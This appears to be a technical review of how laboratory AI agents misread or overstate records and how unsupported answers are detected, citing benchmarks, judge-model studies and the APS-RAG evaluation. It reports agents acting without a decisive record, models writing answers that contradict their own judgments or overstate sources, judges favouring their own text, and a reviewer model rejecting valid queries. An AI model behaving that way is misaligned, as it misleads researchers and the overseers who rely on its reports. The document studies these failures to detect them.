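The rule did not help when the same model used more reasoning. On samples of 100 questions from each set, accuracy stayed level on one set and fell by 7 and 4 points on the other two. The model already read most of what it needed, and the forced reading sometimes used up its remaining steps. A laboratory should therefore check its logs for answers given without reading before it adds such a rule. More reasoning does not always prevent skipped reading either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash skipped reading more often when Roh and Han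 gave it a thinking budget.

Long tool responses create a similar gap. Many tools return the first page of a long list and let the agent request the next. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) reports that coding agents never requested the second page in the logs it examined. If a facility's agent behaves the same way, it won't see a maintenance request on the second page of results.

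Agents may also act when a decisive record is missing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested agents based on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models on 43 cases in which they had to gather evidence before taking an action. When the researchers withheld one decisive record, the agents acted much less often, but they still did so in about half of the completed runs. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record at some point, but possibly only after acting, so the figure doesn't prove that the agent saw the gap and ignored it.

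### Answers that overstate their sources

An agent can read the right document, copy every number correctly and still claim more than the document supports. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, studied this problem in journalism, not in a laboratory. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They then put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning a set of documents, and varied how many of the documents each tool received.

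Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. The three tools differ in many other ways, so the citations may not explain the gap. Tests at the Advanced Photon Source show that the underlying model also affects the rate of unsupported claims.

Most of the errors were overinterpretations of two kinds:

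- **Invented descriptions of a source.** A tool stated that an article was "written for a general audience" when nothing in the article said so.
- **Lost attribution.** A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain fact about TikTok.

An agent could easily lose an attribution when it answers from a logbook. For example, an operator might write "Maria thinks the cavity tripped first", and the agent might report as fact that the cavity tripped first. The cited entry exists and mentions the cavity, so a quick look at it might not reveal the error. If Maria was wrong, the next shift could spend hours on the wrong component.

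Hagar and colleagues report several fabricated quotations, so their conclusion that the models didn't invent facts goes a little too far. One person did all the annotation, and 40 answers on one topic can't establish a general error rate, so the study is more useful for the kinds of error it describes. Asking a model to be accurate doesn't reliably prevent these errors. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, even when explicitly asked to be accurate.

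Newer models still overstate how closely a source matches a question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six GPT-6 and Claude 5-series models on 40 research questions from papers that had just passed peer review at a machine-learning conference. The models had to say whether anyone had already studied each question. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded them from the models' searches.

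In 43 cases, the models described a cited paper as completely or almost completely answering the question, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. The paper typically differed from the question in several important ways, such as method or setting. When the same models checked those papers separately, with the full text where it was available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. On a different set of questions, such checks accepted 230 of 245 correct claims, so the models weren't just rejecting everything.

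GPT-6 Astra showed the largest gap between what it judged and what it wrote. When it had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Most of the others implied that earlier work had already answered much of the question. Zyskind then had software build the answer from the model's yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the papers, which raised the share of plain statements from 8% to 95%. Asking models to state their judgment first helped much less.

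Better models may not solve this by themselves. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and their ordinary answers. Most of the questions were about machine learning, and language models did the grading. GPT-6 Astra both graded the papers and was one of the models tested, but with its answers excluded, the other models still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims.

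Laboratory staff might ask an agent whether anyone has annealed a certain coating at 400 °C in argon. The notebook contains a run at 300 °C in nitrogen, and the agent replies that a colleague has largely covered this. Zyskind's results suggest checking the record's material, temperature and gas separately against the question. Software can automate this kind of check for each claim in an answer.

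### Reading the evidence and deciding what to do

Some laboratory questions ask for a decision, such as what went wrong with a purification or which experiment to run next. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 756 such questions written from real laboratory materials, 664 about organic synthesis and the rest about materials science. Each question includes a short description of the experiment and evidence such as a photograph, a spectrum or an instrument screen. The models received this material directly and had no search tools, so a failed search can't explain a wrong answer.

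Experts wrote a scoring guide for each question, with 0 to 3 points available. Across eight models, scores ranged from 28.8% to 45.8% of the maximum. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6%. Ten people with laboratory experience also answered 100 of the organic synthesis questions:

| Who answered | Score on the 100 questions | Score with the wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| Five PhD participants | 45.9% | not tested |
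| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Five undergraduates | 31.0% | not tested |

The low scores partly reflect strict grading. A plausible answer that missed the key point of the situation could earn at most half a point out of three. Even the PhD participants individually scored only 40.8% to 48.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored within that range.

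For the last column, the researchers replaced each image with one from another question of the same type. The eight models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models used the images, but they could still get about half their usual score from the text and general knowledge. In practice, an agent that has looked at the wrong photograph can still give an answer that sounds reasonable.

Two experts classified the errors of the three best models. Of the errors they identified, 40.0% involved misreading or overlooking evidence, and 35.8% were diagnoses or actions that conflicted with the evidence. The experts found a clear type of error in only 159 of the 266 answers that did not get full marks.

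One example of misreading comes from thin-layer chromatography, where a chemist puts small spots of a sample on a coated plate and a solvent carries the components up it. The spots were fine and the pattern showed that the solvent had the wrong polarity, but the model's diagnosis was badly applied spots and too much sample. A chemist who followed this diagnosis would repeat the test with less sample and get the same problem.

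In another case, a chemist needed to sample a reaction mixture that contained both solid and liquid. The right approach was to take some of each while stirring and dissolve the sample in methanol. The model recommended filtering or spinning out the solid and analyzing only the clear liquid. That works for many samples, but here it would have missed whatever was in the solid.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers, including their own. Their scores agreed closely with those of human experts, but the researchers checked this only on Claude Opus 4.7's answers, so the comparison can't show whether either model favored its own answers.

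The company Gamow Labs tested newer models on choosing the next experiment. Its test, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), has 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, but not the decision itself. The company graded each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. (LAB-Bench is a different test, as is its successor, Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, which can give agents the necessary document directly to separate failed searches from other errors.)

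GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Grok 4.7, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 18% and 30%. The agents were better at reading past results than at choosing what to do next. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The company's claim that agents "excel" at interpreting earlier experiments overstates a pass rate of 47%.

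In one task, the records covered four compounds that kill cells. One of them strongly activated a signaling pathway within 15 minutes, but nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the cells' deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test and then ranked it second. In another task, which asked for the best condition for cutting DNA into fragments, all five agents chose the one that gave the larger main fragment size and ignored signs that some of the DNA remained uncut.

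Reilly and colleagues then took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. GPT-6 Astra then got all five decisions right. In the task about the four compounds, the added sentence was an instruction to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and the score rose from 20% to 75%. In the DNA task, the score rose only from 35% to 40%, even though the main decision was now correct.

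Gamow Labs takes this as evidence that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems plausible, but people who knew the answer wrote the hints, and a researcher facing a new decision wouldn't know which hint to add. The tests are small, with one run per task, and the company reworked any task that a model passed too easily. The grading treats the laboratory's decision as correct, though another experiment might have been just as good. The company also offers to produce such tasks for customers, so it benefits if agents appear to need them.

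## How unsupported answers are detected

A wrong answer from a laboratory agent usually reads as well as a right one, so a person or a program has to compare it with the records to find the error. Most automatic methods split the answer into claims and test each claim against the passage it cites. If that passage gives an outdated kanamycin concentration, an answer that copies it accurately will pass most of these tests because the passage supports the claim.

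### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose the agent replies: "The current stock is 50 mg/mL, so add 0.25 mL to 250 mL of medium. An older entry lists 10 mg/mL. The new batch keeps for a year at −20 °C." It cites the old entry for the 10 mg/mL and the colleague's later entry for everything else. The reply contains four claims:

| Claim | What the cited entry contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The current stock is 50 mg/mL | "new batch, 50 mg/mL", under a title that mentions kanamycin | supported |
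| 250 mL of medium needs 0.25 mL of stock | the concentration, but no volume | supported if the checker also sees the calculation |
| An older entry lists 10 mg/mL | 10 mg/mL | supported |
| The new batch keeps for a year at −20 °C | nothing about storage | unsupported |

Three of the four claims have support, so the answer's faithfulness score is 75%. The first verdict is slightly too lenient, because the later entry supports the number but doesn't rule out another batch made since then.

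*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) represents claims as triplets, which here would include (kanamycin stock, concentration, 50 mg/mL). Triplets are easy to check one by one, but splitting an answer into triplets can lose a condition. For example, "If you use the new bottle, add 0.25 mL" might become a plain instruction to add 0.25 mL. If the splitting program leaves out a claim, no later step will check it.

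The share of unsupported claims also makes an agent look better than the share of affected answers does. If 8% of claims are unsupported, and the errors are independent, the chance that a ten-claim answer contains at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

If 8% of claims are unsupported and errors occur independently, 57% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. The real figure is probably lower, because one failed search can spoil several claims in the same answer. For example, a hundred ten-claim answers would contain 80 unsupported claims, but if these came in groups of four, they would affect only 20 answers. Reporting both the share of claims that are unsupported and the share of answers that contain one is therefore useful.

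### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a small language model trained to compare a passage with a claim. It returns the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared a classifier called DeBERTa with three small general-purpose language models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. For each claim, a search picked the five most relevant sentences from the source document. All four models received these sentences and chose one of three verdicts: "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The main score, macro-F1, combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each verdict, then averages the three scores. Its maximum is 1.

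| Checker | Macro-F1 | Supported claims it accepted | Claims without enough evidence it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.316 | 68% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.639 | 82% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.720 | 74% | 6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 63% | 3% |

The last column matters most to a laboratory because it counts the unsupported claims that the checker let through. Qwen3 let through the fewest, but more than a third of the supported claims did not pass its check.

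The classifier's low score is largely the fault of the software around it. The classifier judged each sentence separately, and the software then calculated

support share = S / (S + C)

where S and C are the probabilities of support and contradiction, weighted by each sentence's relevance and added up over the five sentences. The software accepted a claim if the share was at least 0.52, and the probability of "neither" played no part. For one claim without enough evidence, 97% of the weighted probability was on "neither", which was the right verdict. The remaining 3% leaned slightly toward support and gave a share of 0.551, so the software accepted the claim.

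Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had chosen this rule and its threshold using 166 claims, none of which had "not enough evidence" as the right verdict. On the part of the final test that also lacked such claims, the classifier got 74% right, about the same as the language models. A laboratory that wants a cheap classifier could therefore still use one if it tunes the threshold on examples that include unsupported claims. The problem of judging one sentence at a time is harder to fix, because a classifier given only "new batch, 50 mg/mL" can't identify the batch as kanamycin.

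The researchers also tried accepting "support" or "contradict" only when the classifier and a language model agreed, and otherwise returning "not enough evidence". With Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones. Of the claims that the combination accepted, 94% had support, the same as for Qwen3 alone. Adding a weak second checker to a good one therefore seems to produce mostly false alarms. The combination helped the weaker models somewhat, raising the share of accepted claims that had support from 75% to 82% for Mistral.

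### Judge models as claim-checkers

A judge model receives grading instructions, the evidence, a claim or whole answer to check, and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a verdict. *HalluPeer* (2026), a paper on unsupported statements in scientific peer reviews, includes a prompt that has the judge give the strongest evidence for a sentence, then the strongest evidence against it, and then a verdict of true or false. A person can check the verdict quickly because the evidence is next to it. The prompt also has the judge pass any purely subjective statement. This suits peer reviews, but in a laboratory the judge might pass "the old aliquots should be fine", which needs evidence.

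Written reasoning can also make the verdict more accurate. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), it raised a small claim-checker's accuracy by 20.6 points, and by 14.7 points on scientific claims.

Even a strong judge needs the right evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same claims and instructions with three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | 63 general claims | 55 climate claims |
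|---|---|---|
| The correct evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Results of a simple word-based search | 38.1% | 60.0% |

The judge did much worse on the general claims with poor search results than with no evidence. One likely reason is that it relied on irrelevant passages and judged the evidence insufficient, when its own knowledge would have given the right verdict. A judge cannot fall back on its own knowledge to check claims about a particular laboratory, such as claims about its freezer.

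A faithfulness test needs no search because it uses the passage that the answer cites. To test correctness, the judge has to find the evidence itself. If it searches the same index in the same way as the agent, it may also miss the later kanamycin entry and approve 1.25 mL.

### Claims about tables and figures

*SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on claims about the tables and figures in research papers. Most claims appeared twice, once with the original image and once with a slightly altered copy meant to make the claim false. Judging each image separately, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.3 out of 100 on macro-F1 and judged both images correctly for 74.4% of the pairs. When it saw both images together and had to choose which one supported the claim, it was right 97.7% of the time.

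The team's official test scores of about 98% also relied on the pairs. Its software matched identical claims and assumed that exactly one image in each pair was genuine. A laboratory has only one copy of a record, so the scores for separate images are a better guide to what it can expect. Bao and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 at first appeared to score 99.4% because their program had mistakenly used pairing data.

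Some alterations create no inconsistency for a judge to detect. If someone swaps two names in a chart's legend, even a judge that reads the chart perfectly will accept the false claim. With the pairing, a combination of three models judged 96.7% of pairs correctly when a table value had been changed, but only 80.4% when category labels had been swapped.

A second source can sometimes expose such an alteration. Bao and colleagues compared images with the text of the paper, which in one case revealed a table value of 80.52% where the text gave 85.52%. Across the whole test, this raised accuracy only from 93.5% to 93.6%, mostly because the text often didn't contain the information that someone had altered.

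### How well judges agree with people

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, but simple percentage agreement can mislead. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with a careful human grader 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. Both are 0.9 for the judge that approves everything, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judge models, found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 points for every model. Some judges also moved as many as 14 places in the ranking between tests, so a judge that does well in one field may be a poor choice in another.

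Results vary across three other studies. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a university's policy assistant. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade whether answers recalled all the required knowledge. *SecRespond* (2026) had three judges follow a detailed scoring guide for computer-security investigations.

| Study | What the judge assessed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
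| *Unjamming Deferrals* | correctness | 0.144 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | support from the retrieved passages | 0.400 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | recall of the required knowledge | 0.815–0.877 |
| *SecRespond* | steps in an investigation | 0.94 |

The studies use different versions of kappa, so small differences between their scores mean little. The large gap is probably due partly to the scoring guide and partly to how clear-cut the questions were. None of the material came from a laboratory notebook.

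A judge's scores can be accurate on average even when it misjudges individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 gave an average support score of 1.667 out of 2 and people gave 1.632, which the paper describes as close alignment. But they often disagreed about individual answers, with a kappa of 0.400. GPT-5.4 was also more lenient on correctness, with an average of 1.442 against people's 1.240. Average scores are good enough for comparing two versions of an agent, but a researcher about to use an answer in the lab needs the verdict on that answer to be right.

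Judges have several known biases:

- **Position.** Bao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 97% of the time when the right image came first and 82% when it came second. Judging each answer separately avoids this. Otherwise, the software can ask in both orders and accept the verdict only if it stays the same.
- **Preference for its own text.** *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that judges favor text they generated, and that later research linked this to how familiar the text seems to the judge. Using another company's model as the judge may therefore reduce the bias without removing it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that this bias can distort comparisons between models even when a judge agrees well with people overall.
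- **Leniency.** When the models in *SciTrue* gave both images in a pair the same verdict, they chose "supported" 65 times and "refuted" 31 times.
- **Length.** Judges used to prefer longer answers, but *Reliability without Validity* found very little of this in any of its 21 models.

### Citation recall, citation precision and quotations

*Zero hallucinated citations*, the company DeSci's account of testing its research assistant, explains how the ScholarQABench test uses two common citation scores. Citation recall measures whether the cited passages support the claims attached to them, and citation precision measures whether the passages are necessary or just noise.

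In the kanamycin reply, three of the four claims have a supporting citation if the checker accepts the calculation, so citation recall is 75%. If the agent had also cited an irrelevant protocol page for the first claim, three of the reply's five citations would be useful, and citation precision would be 60%. Faithfulness can differ from citation recall because it may count support from any passage the agent retrieved. If the agent retrieved both the old entry and the later one but cited the old one for the 50 mg/mL figure, the claim is faithful but the citation doesn't support it.

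The outdated answer, "The stock is 10 mg/mL" with a link to the old entry, scores 100% on both citation recall and citation precision.

A simpler check is to confirm that the cited document exists. Aaron Tay, of Singapore Management University's library, writes that specialized academic search tools almost never invent a reference. A real paper may not support the sentence that cites it, so this check doesn't replace the others.

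If the agent has to quote its evidence word for word, an ordinary program can check the quotation. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues gave three tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The tools had to fill in a table row for each article, including a quotation and its page. A script searched for each quotation on the given page and in the rest of the article, ignoring differences in spacing and hyphenation.

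| Tool | Quotations | Word for word | Passing mentions classed as substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100 | 100 | 79% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 101 | 101 | 40% |
| NotebookLM | 101 | 94 | 77% |

NotebookLM changed or dropped words in the other seven quotations without marking the changes. It also gave the wrong page number for 52 of its 94 exact quotations, which would slow down anyone checking them by hand.

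The last column shows that a quotation check can miss misread articles. The tools' quotations were nearly all genuine, but the tools often classed the 84 articles that mention the Spanish plume only in passing as substantial discussions of it.

Al Kalbani and colleagues also had each tool write a review of the articles. One review described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do. An expert reviewer noticed that the original definition is different: the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The review's sentence would have passed a citation check, as the old kanamycin entry does.

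### Required facts

Testing the claims in an answer can't reveal what the answer leaves out. For this, people write a list of the facts that a good answer must contain, often called nuggets, and a program or a judge marks each one as present or absent. Nugget recall is the share that is present. The list for the kanamycin question might be:

1. The current stock is 50 mg/mL.
2. The volume to add is 0.25 mL.
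3. An older entry gives a different strength.

The answer "add 0.25 mL" passes because it contains one of the three accepted answers on the list. "The stock is 10 mg/mL, so add 1.25 mL" contains none of them and fails, so this method catches the outdated value that the citation scores miss. It works only if somebody keeps the list up to date. If the laboratory changes its stock again and nobody edits the list, the test will mark the right answer as wrong.

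Nugget recall doesn't penalize extra claims. The reply with the invented storage advice scores 100% because it contains all three facts, so nugget recall needs to be paired with a faithfulness test. Nugget recall also requires questions with known answers, which limits it to test sets. A plain percentage gives every fact the same weight, so omitting a volume lowers the score as much as omitting a remark about the old entry, even though the volume matters more.

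A strong model can grade answers fairly well. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 40.7% of answers as complete on average, and human graders rated 39.2% as complete.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Software can check for unsupported answers without a reference answer by asking the agent the same question several times, converting the answers to a common unit and counting how many agree. Suppose ten runs of the kanamycin question give 0.25 mL six times, 1.25 mL three times and 0.5 mL once. Agreement is 60%, which is low for a question with one right answer. Such low agreement suggests that the agent is guessing or choosing between conflicting entries, so a person should check the records.

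High agreement is much less informative. If every search returns only the old entry, all ten runs will probably give 1.25 mL. Rewording the question and repeating the search for each run helps somewhat, because one wording may find the later entry. If the software reuses the same passages, the runs test only how consistently the model reads them.

Studies show that judge models can be highly consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. In *Reliability without Validity*, judges that gave the same verdict each time often had a severe position bias. A laboratory can reasonably treat disagreement as a warning, but it shouldn't approve an answer because of agreement alone.

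### Abstention tests

An abstention test measures whether the agent declines to answer when the evidence is insufficient. It needs one set of questions that can be answered from the records and another set that can't. The easiest way to make the second set is to remove the relevant records from a copy of the index, as Rossi and colleagues did with ship manuals. The test produces two rates: how often the agent declines when it should, and how often it declines when it shouldn't. The second rate is necessary because an agent that never answers gets a perfect score on the first.

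The "not enough evidence" verdicts in the study by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues show the same trade-off for single claims. Qwen3 correctly gave this verdict for 96% of the claims without enough evidence, but it also gave it for 34% of the supported claims. The rates for Llama 3.1 were 93% and 24%.

For the kanamycin question, the correct response depends on which records the laboratory removes. If it removes both entries, a good agent reports that it found no stock concentration. If it removes only the later entry, the agent still has a clear record of 10 mg/mL and no reason to decline. It will answer 1.25 mL, and an abstention test shouldn't count that as a failure. The second version is still worth running because it shows whether the agent mentions the date of the entry it used.

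### Testing the detector

Detectors also make mistakes, so a laboratory should test one on answers whose quality is already known. For chemistry, *ChemLit-QA* (Wellawatte, Guo and Lederbauer, 2025) provides more than 1,000 entries, each with a question, an answer and the passage it is based on. An automated system based on GPT-4 Turbo generated and filtered the entries, and chemists then evaluated them. Two smaller sets cover hallucination detection and questions that require several steps of reasoning.

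A simple test would pair each answer with its own passage, which the detector should accept, and then with a passage from another entry, which the detector should usually reject. A harder test would change one number or unit in an answer, which is closer to the errors that matter in a laboratory. The dataset comes from published literature, so it contains no hurried notes or mentions of replaced stock solutions, and a laboratory would have to add those from its own records.

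The results then have to be read against how common bad answers are. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 answers are bad, and that a detector catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Good answers | 91 | 819 | 910 |
| Total | 163 | 837 | 1,000 |

About 2% of the answers that pass the detector are bad, compared with 9% of all answers. But 18 bad answers still get through, and more than half of the 163 flags are false alarms. If the agent improves until only 20 answers in 1,000 are bad, the same detector flags 114 answers, of which 16 are bad. Staff may well stop reading the warnings if six out of seven are mistaken.

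*GhostCite* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test in which 13 models sorted 50 valid and 50 invalid references. ERNIE identified all 50 invalid references but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. Its recall was therefore 100%, which the paper mislabels as precision. Its precision was about 53%, because only 50 of the 94 references it rejected were invalid. Its accuracy of 56% was still the best of the 13 models, which averaged 38%, worse than guessing.

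### The checks in Bayer's PRINCE

PRINCE, Bayer's system for questions about drug safety studies, uses several of these methods at different points. Kulkarni describes a "Reflection Agent" that compares the retrieved evidence with the question before the system writes an answer. If evidence is missing, the agent writes follow-up questions and the system searches again. In the finished answer, users can hover over any sentence to see the source document, page and exact quotation. This makes checking by hand much quicker, but users still have to do it.

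Bayer also scores answers automatically. When developers significantly change the workflow, prompts or models, they run a set of questions with reference answers prepared by experts. The scores include faithfulness, the relevance of the retrieved passages and accuracy against the reference. Every day, the system also scores answers to real users' questions. These questions have no reference answers, so the daily scores cover properties such as faithfulness and relevance to the question, but can't directly measure correctness.

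PRINCE once had a language model review database queries that another model wrote. According to Kulkarni, the team removed this step because the reviewer sometimes rejected valid queries and didn't improve accuracy enough to justify the delay. A rule-based check still blocks any query that would change or delete data.

An answer that faithfully copies an outdated value would pass the daily scoring. This is probably less of a problem for Bayer than for a laboratory with a shared freezer, because PRINCE's main sources are approved reports of finished studies. In both places, because the scoring runs as a daily batch job, a scientist may have used an answer hours before the system scores it.

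## Measured results at the Advanced Photon Source

Earlier reports on facility assistants mostly gave search scores or example answers. In July 2026, Sainju and colleagues published a broader evaluation of APS-RAG, the assistant at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), Argonne's X-ray facility. They measured search quality, answer quality and unsupported claims on the same 50 questions, then removed components one at a time. Over two months of use, staff had asked the system about eight questions a day.

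### Records and test questions

APS-RAG indexes eight sources. The last column counts tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

| Source | Contents | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BELY | scientific logbook | 4,500 | 4.2 million |
| ICMS | procedures, specifications, reports | 5,800 | 20.6 million |
| Work requests | maintenance and replacement jobs | 17,300 | 0.8 million |
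| Staff chat | messages about operations | 9,400 | 0.8 million |
| Internal wikis | reference pages by group | 200 | 0.1 million |
| Beam downtime | structured records of lost beam time | 103,000 | 1.9 million |
| SDDS | user guides for data-handling software | 600 | 0.4 million |
| OAG applications | code and descriptions of operators' programs | 700 | 0.2 million |

A ninth source, the archive of machine readings, supplies data on request. The team left the wikis and the downtime records out of the test because it added them after finalizing the test collection. Together they make up almost three-quarters of the documents but about 7% of the text.

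GPT-5.4 wrote the test, called APS-Bench, in five stages:

1. The team searched the records with vocabulary typical of each source and question type, then sampled passages from the results.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote a question that each passage could answer, with five real staff questions as examples of style.
3. The team set the difficulty from the question's structure, such as the number of passages it required.
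4. It discarded near-duplicates and any question whose source passage a separate search couldn't find.
5. Keyword, vector and graph searches gathered evidence for a new reference answer, which a model split into 3 to 10 facts. At least two of these were "vital", meaning that any acceptable answer must contain them.

Stage 4 removes many of the questions on which retrieval would fail, and the remaining questions borrow their wording from the records, which helps keyword search. Sainju and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on what staff would get with their own questions. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) reports the same tendency with older models. On four document collections, the systems tested consistently did worse on questions written by humans than on questions written by GPT-4o.

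The published question list has other problems. Three questions ask how to restore power to the same radio-frequency cavity, and all three rely on the same passage. The last two questions ask for the same check of the same detector, so the filter for near-duplicates missed at least one pair. One "hard" question states that one power supply has tripped and another has failed and needs replacing. It then asks which two power-supply problems operators should address, so a model could answer it without any records.

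The test also provides almost no evidence of whether the system declines questions when it should. The main text describes 49 answerable questions and one that the system should decline, but the table of the test's composition lists 50 answerable questions and none to decline.

### Separate models for answering and judging

GPT-5.4 wrote APS-RAG's answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The team chose judges from a different model family because models tend to rate their own text more highly.

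Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this tendency with 620 questions from practicing doctors. Eight models answered every question, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, that model's bias is 2. Both rankings are of the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes good answers. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

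Having a different model from the same family judge the answers isn't enough to remove bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open-weight model families, with no judge grading its own text. Judges still gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did.

The separation at APS is incomplete because GPT-5.4 also wrote the questions and helped produce the reference answers that Claude compared with GPT's answers.

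A Gemini model rescored the full system's answers as a second check. It agreed closely with Claude on individual facts (a kappa of about 0.8), and the recall score hardly changed. However, two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judge models with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as the raters did, but they agreed with the raters only 58% and 66% as much as the raters agreed with each other. On a criterion with checkable answers, the figure was 88%.

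Graders can usually check whether an answer contains a certain fact, so the kappa at APS is fairly reassuring. This kind of scoring is more reliable for averages than for single questions. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) reports that automatic scoring of required facts ranked whole systems much as human scoring did. For individual topics, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.54, where 1 means the same order.

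### The corrective score

In APS-RAG's slower "Thinking" mode, the software scores each draft answer and searches again if the score is too low:

s = 0.4ρ + 0.3g + 0.3c − 0.05n

Here ρ is the relevance of the retrieved evidence, g is how well the evidence supports the draft, and c is the draft's completeness. The last term counts the names in the draft, such as devices or faults, that the software can't verify in its knowledge graph. A draft needs a score of at least 0.4 to pass.

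Suppose that an operator asks why the beam was lost last night, and consider two possible drafts:

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Support | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Completeness | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Unverified names | 1, so −0.05 | 2, so −0.10 |
| Score | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Draft A passes but draft B fails, so the software broadens the question and changes its search method, for example from all three searches to vector search alone. It also searches again, whatever the score, if less than half the evidence passes a relevance check or the draft contains three or more unverified names. After two extra rounds, it returns its best draft, even if that draft still fails. The interface should mark such answers clearly.

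A draft can also pass when the evidence supports none of it. If the evidence is fully relevant and the draft is complete, the score is still 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.7. A separate minimum for support would prevent this. The formula also has no term for the age of a record, so an answer based on the old kanamycin entry could score 1.

Sainju and colleagues set the weights by hand. When they raised the threshold to 0.5, nearly every answer changed, which suggests that most drafts score below 0.5. Answer quality improved slightly as the threshold rose, leveled off at 0.7 to 0.8, and fell at 0.9. This test used only 19 questions, and the uncertainty was large.

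The two-round limit has better support. When the threshold was set at 0.9, almost every draft failed. One extra round then raised the share of supported claims from about 89% to 91%, but the share fell to 81–84% when four or five rounds were allowed. Extra searching also takes time. Ten difficult questions took an average of 89 to 140 seconds each, depending on which model planned the search.

Before the corrective score, Claude Haiku 4.5 runs a cheaper self-critique step that checks whether the draft answers the question, cites its sources well and is concise. If the draft fails this check, the system rewrites it once without searching again.

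### Recall and unsupported claims

The team compared five versions of the system, from plain keyword search to the full version. Recall here is the share of vital facts that the answers contained.

| Version | Recall | Unsupported claims | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 63.8% | 11.2% | 58.8% |
| Keyword and vector search | 65.5% | 9.4% | 65.0% |
| The same, with corrective loop | 66.1% | 7.9% | 60.6% |
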